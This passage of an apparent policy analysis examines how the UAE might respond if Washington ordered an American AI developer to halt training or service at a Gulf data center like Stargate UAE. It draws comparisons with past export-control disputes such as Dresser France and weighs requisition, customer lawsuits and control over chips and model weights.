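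In 1982, by contrast, Dresser's managers in Dallas needed French employees to hold back the compressors. The developer can stop the run without help from anyone in the Gulf, and can protect its local staff from punishment by not involving them.

The host could prevent a remote shutdown only if it acted first. It could send officials to the control room, forbid technicians to follow instructions from abroad and cut the site's outside connections. Cutting the connections might end the training run, if the software has to contact the developer's systems to keep working. Otherwise the run could continue for a while without supervision. But a run uses so many chips that some fail frequently, and someone who understands the software then has to restart the run from a checkpoint. Local technicians may be able to replace a server but not know how to correct a model whose training has gone wrong.

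Washington would want to check that the run had stopped. According to The Next Web, G42 has built monitoring to American specifications into its data centers, so American officials might be able to see whether the chips were active. The host could disconnect the monitoring, but Washington would then know that something was wrong.

Within weeks, the host could use its law to requisition the site, replace the managers of the operator's subsidiary or hand the work to the local owner's staff. The owner could also sue the operator for breach of contract, which would let the government stay in the background, as the French government did in 1965. But a court order to resume work would achieve little if local staff lacked the developer's keys.

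It is unclear whether the UAE has a law like a blocking statute. Brookings, CSIS and Just Security do not mention one, though Brookings leaves its survey of hosts' legal powers to later papers. The UAE may not need such a law, since Argentina relied on pressuring the carmakers in 1974 and the Emirati government already has great influence over G42. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that Emirati officials can direct the state-owned utilities, so the government can also decide who gets electricity.

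The American operator would have more reason to care about the legal basis for the host state's order, because it might have to plead foreign sovereign compulsion in a US court. A written order under a named law would be much better evidence than a phone call from a ruler's office.

A European government would have to get the law behind the American order added to the annex of the EU blocking statute, or use another power. France could requisition the service, and the Dutch government could try the 1952 law it used at Nexperia.

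An Emirati takeover might not break American export rules at first. The July rule approves Emirati government agencies as users of advanced chips, so a ministry could argue that it needed no license to take over the chips, as long as it did not use them in ways that other American rules restrict. The approval does not cover state-owned companies, so they could not make that argument.

Washington could respond before a local court ruled. A denial order against the site's owner, like the one against Dresser France, would immediately end lawful support from American suppliers. If Washington also revoked permission to import chips, that would prevent the site from expanding but would not disable the chips already there.

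**Within months**, the host could erase the machines and use them for something else. It would need its own engineers, and Just Security notes that G42 has less talent and capacity than the largest American cloud companies. It would also need another model. CSIS describes China as the leader in open-source models, which a local company could run without the developer's permission. But the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, so using a Chinese model could end any chance of getting more chips.

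A host with a good stock of spare parts might use the site for years, with fewer working machines each year. Companies normally replace AI chips and servers every three to six years, according to the Carnegie paper, but partly because newer ones are better. Nexperia's Chinese factory found new wafers within a year, but a Gulf state would have far more trouble replacing Nvidia's best chips.

The American order would probably stop this run, but the host would keep a valuable site that it could use for other work. This assumes the developer wants to obey. A developer that had spent heavily on the run might leave working credentials with local staff and then claim that the host had compelled it. The US government accused Dresser of inviting the French order, and in an AI case prosecutors could look for evidence of similar conduct in the computer logs, which normally record who changed the credentials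 and when.

### If the host wants its own customers served

Suppose Washington orders the developer to stop all its work at the site, and the host does not care about the training run but wants its own customers served. Stargate UAE's partners plan to serve many such customers. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the site would connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to advanced models, and OpenAI promised in *Introducing Stargate UAE* to enable ChatGPT throughout the country. Abu Dhabi residents already use health services and renew licenses through TAMM, a platform that is a collaboration between G42, Microsoft and OpenAI. A sudden cut-off could disrupt daily life as well as an industrial project.

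The host has a better chance here because running a finished model is much easier than training a new one. The weights no longer change, and a fault in one group of machines doesn't have to affect the others. If local staff had a readable copy of the weights and the software to run it, they could keep the service going for months. The model would fall behind newer ones, and nobody would fix security flaws that outsiders found in it.

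If the local staff lack the keys, or if the site depends on the developer's systems in America to check each user's account, the service could stop as abruptly as the prosecutor's email did in The Hague. Having the chips in the host country would then give customers little protection. A host that wants a dependable service should ask, before it signs a contract, whether its own staff can run the model without a connection to America.

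The customers would also have a good legal case. A hospital or bank with a contract could sue in a local court, and a judge could order the operator to continue the service, as a German court did for Bank Melli.

Washington would have less reason to insist on cutting off service to local customers. If it feared the new model, it could stop the training and let an older model keep answering questions. It could also license the service, as it licensed cloud services to the International Criminal Court. Either would be an obvious compromise between the two governments, unless Washington wanted to pressure the host government itself. In that case, harming local customers would be part of the purpose, and a license would defeat it.

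### If the host forbids the removal of chips or data

After the run has stopped, the American companies might want to leave, and the host might forbid them to remove chips or data. The host would probably keep the chips, because the companies could not ship thousands of servers without its consent. Epoch AI puts the cost of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts at $7.6 billion, and chips and servers usually account for most of the cost of an AI data center.

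If G42 owned the chips, its American partners would normally have no right to take them away. If Oracle owned them, the ban would come close to a seizure, and Oracle could demand compensation. In either case, Washington could make the chips less useful by withholding software and spare parts, but it could not get them back.

A host state that banned exporting the chips would be defying an American company, but the ban might suit Washington in one respect, because Washington has long feared that chips in the Gulf could end up in China. Brookings notes that some data center chips, including the H100, are small enough to smuggle. A host that guarded them carefully would help prevent that.

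Data are harder to keep in the country because a copy can leave over the network. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send abroad in about 27 minutes. The developer would probably already have a copy in the United States, so the ban would seldom deprive it of its model.

The developer would worry more about the copy that stayed behind. If it had encrypted the saved weights, it could destroy the keys and leave the host with unreadable files. But chips usually need the weights in readable form while the model runs, so officials who seized a working machine might be able to recover them. Some chips have security features that make this harder. The developer would be safest shutting the model down before the officials arrived, so whoever acts first again has an advantage.

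Local managers might break the host's order if they helped to erase the weights, and an American order if they protected them. An engineer in California could erase them without the managers' help, but might then face legal action on a later visit to the Gulf.

The building would also hold records belonging to Emirati ministries, banks and patients. The host state has a much stronger claim to those records than to the developer's weights. An Emirati order to preserve the records would not conflict with an American order to stop training, and a careful developer would store them separately from the weights.

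### How far the earlier cases apply

The host's law would bind the managers and technicians at a Gulf site, as French law bound the employees of Dresser France. France could expect most of Dresser's French staff to stay, but the UAE may find it harder to keep its specialists. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI workers were educated there. Many could presumably return to another country if a dispute made their work dangerous, unless the government stopped them from leaving.

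A private lawsuit could also start the conflict, as it did over Fruehauf's trailers and Sensor's geophones. The site's owner and customers could sue to enforce their contracts, although those contracts might require arbitration in another country. Supervising months of skilled work on a new model would be much harder for a court than checking whether a company has delivered geophones, so the court might prefer to award damages for an abandoned training run instead of ordering the company to finish it.

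The comparison with Dresser France fails in a more important way. A compressor works once it has shipped, whereas a computing site needs continuing support, some of which the developer can withdraw within minutes. With local resources alone, a site could seldom train an American developer's new model, but it might be able to serve customers with a finished one.

American officials might also care more about stopping a model they considered dangerous than they did about trailers, cars and pipelines, and they might accept a far worse quarrel with an ally to do it.

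Gulf hosts also depend on American protection, which gives them reason to think carefully before defying Washington over a training run. Iran has threatened to attack Stargate UAE, which is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed. Iranian strikes in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. According to The Straits Times, the UAE is considering spreading the rest of the planned Stargate campus over several locations, putting some of it underground and adding air defenses.

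This dependence may not be decisive. West Germany relied on American troops in 1982, but its companies still shipped turbines for the Soviet pipeline. The United States also needs its Gulf bases and could not withdraw protection from the UAE without harming itself. Assurances between the two governments might prevent a dispute, but Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) shows that Washington's promise of continued chip access depends on "demonstrable security compliance".

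The host may also have influence over the developer as an investor. Gulf funds are reportedly discussing whether to join a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A developer that needed the money would have a reason to ask Washington for a delay or an exemption before stopping the run, even if the host issued no order.
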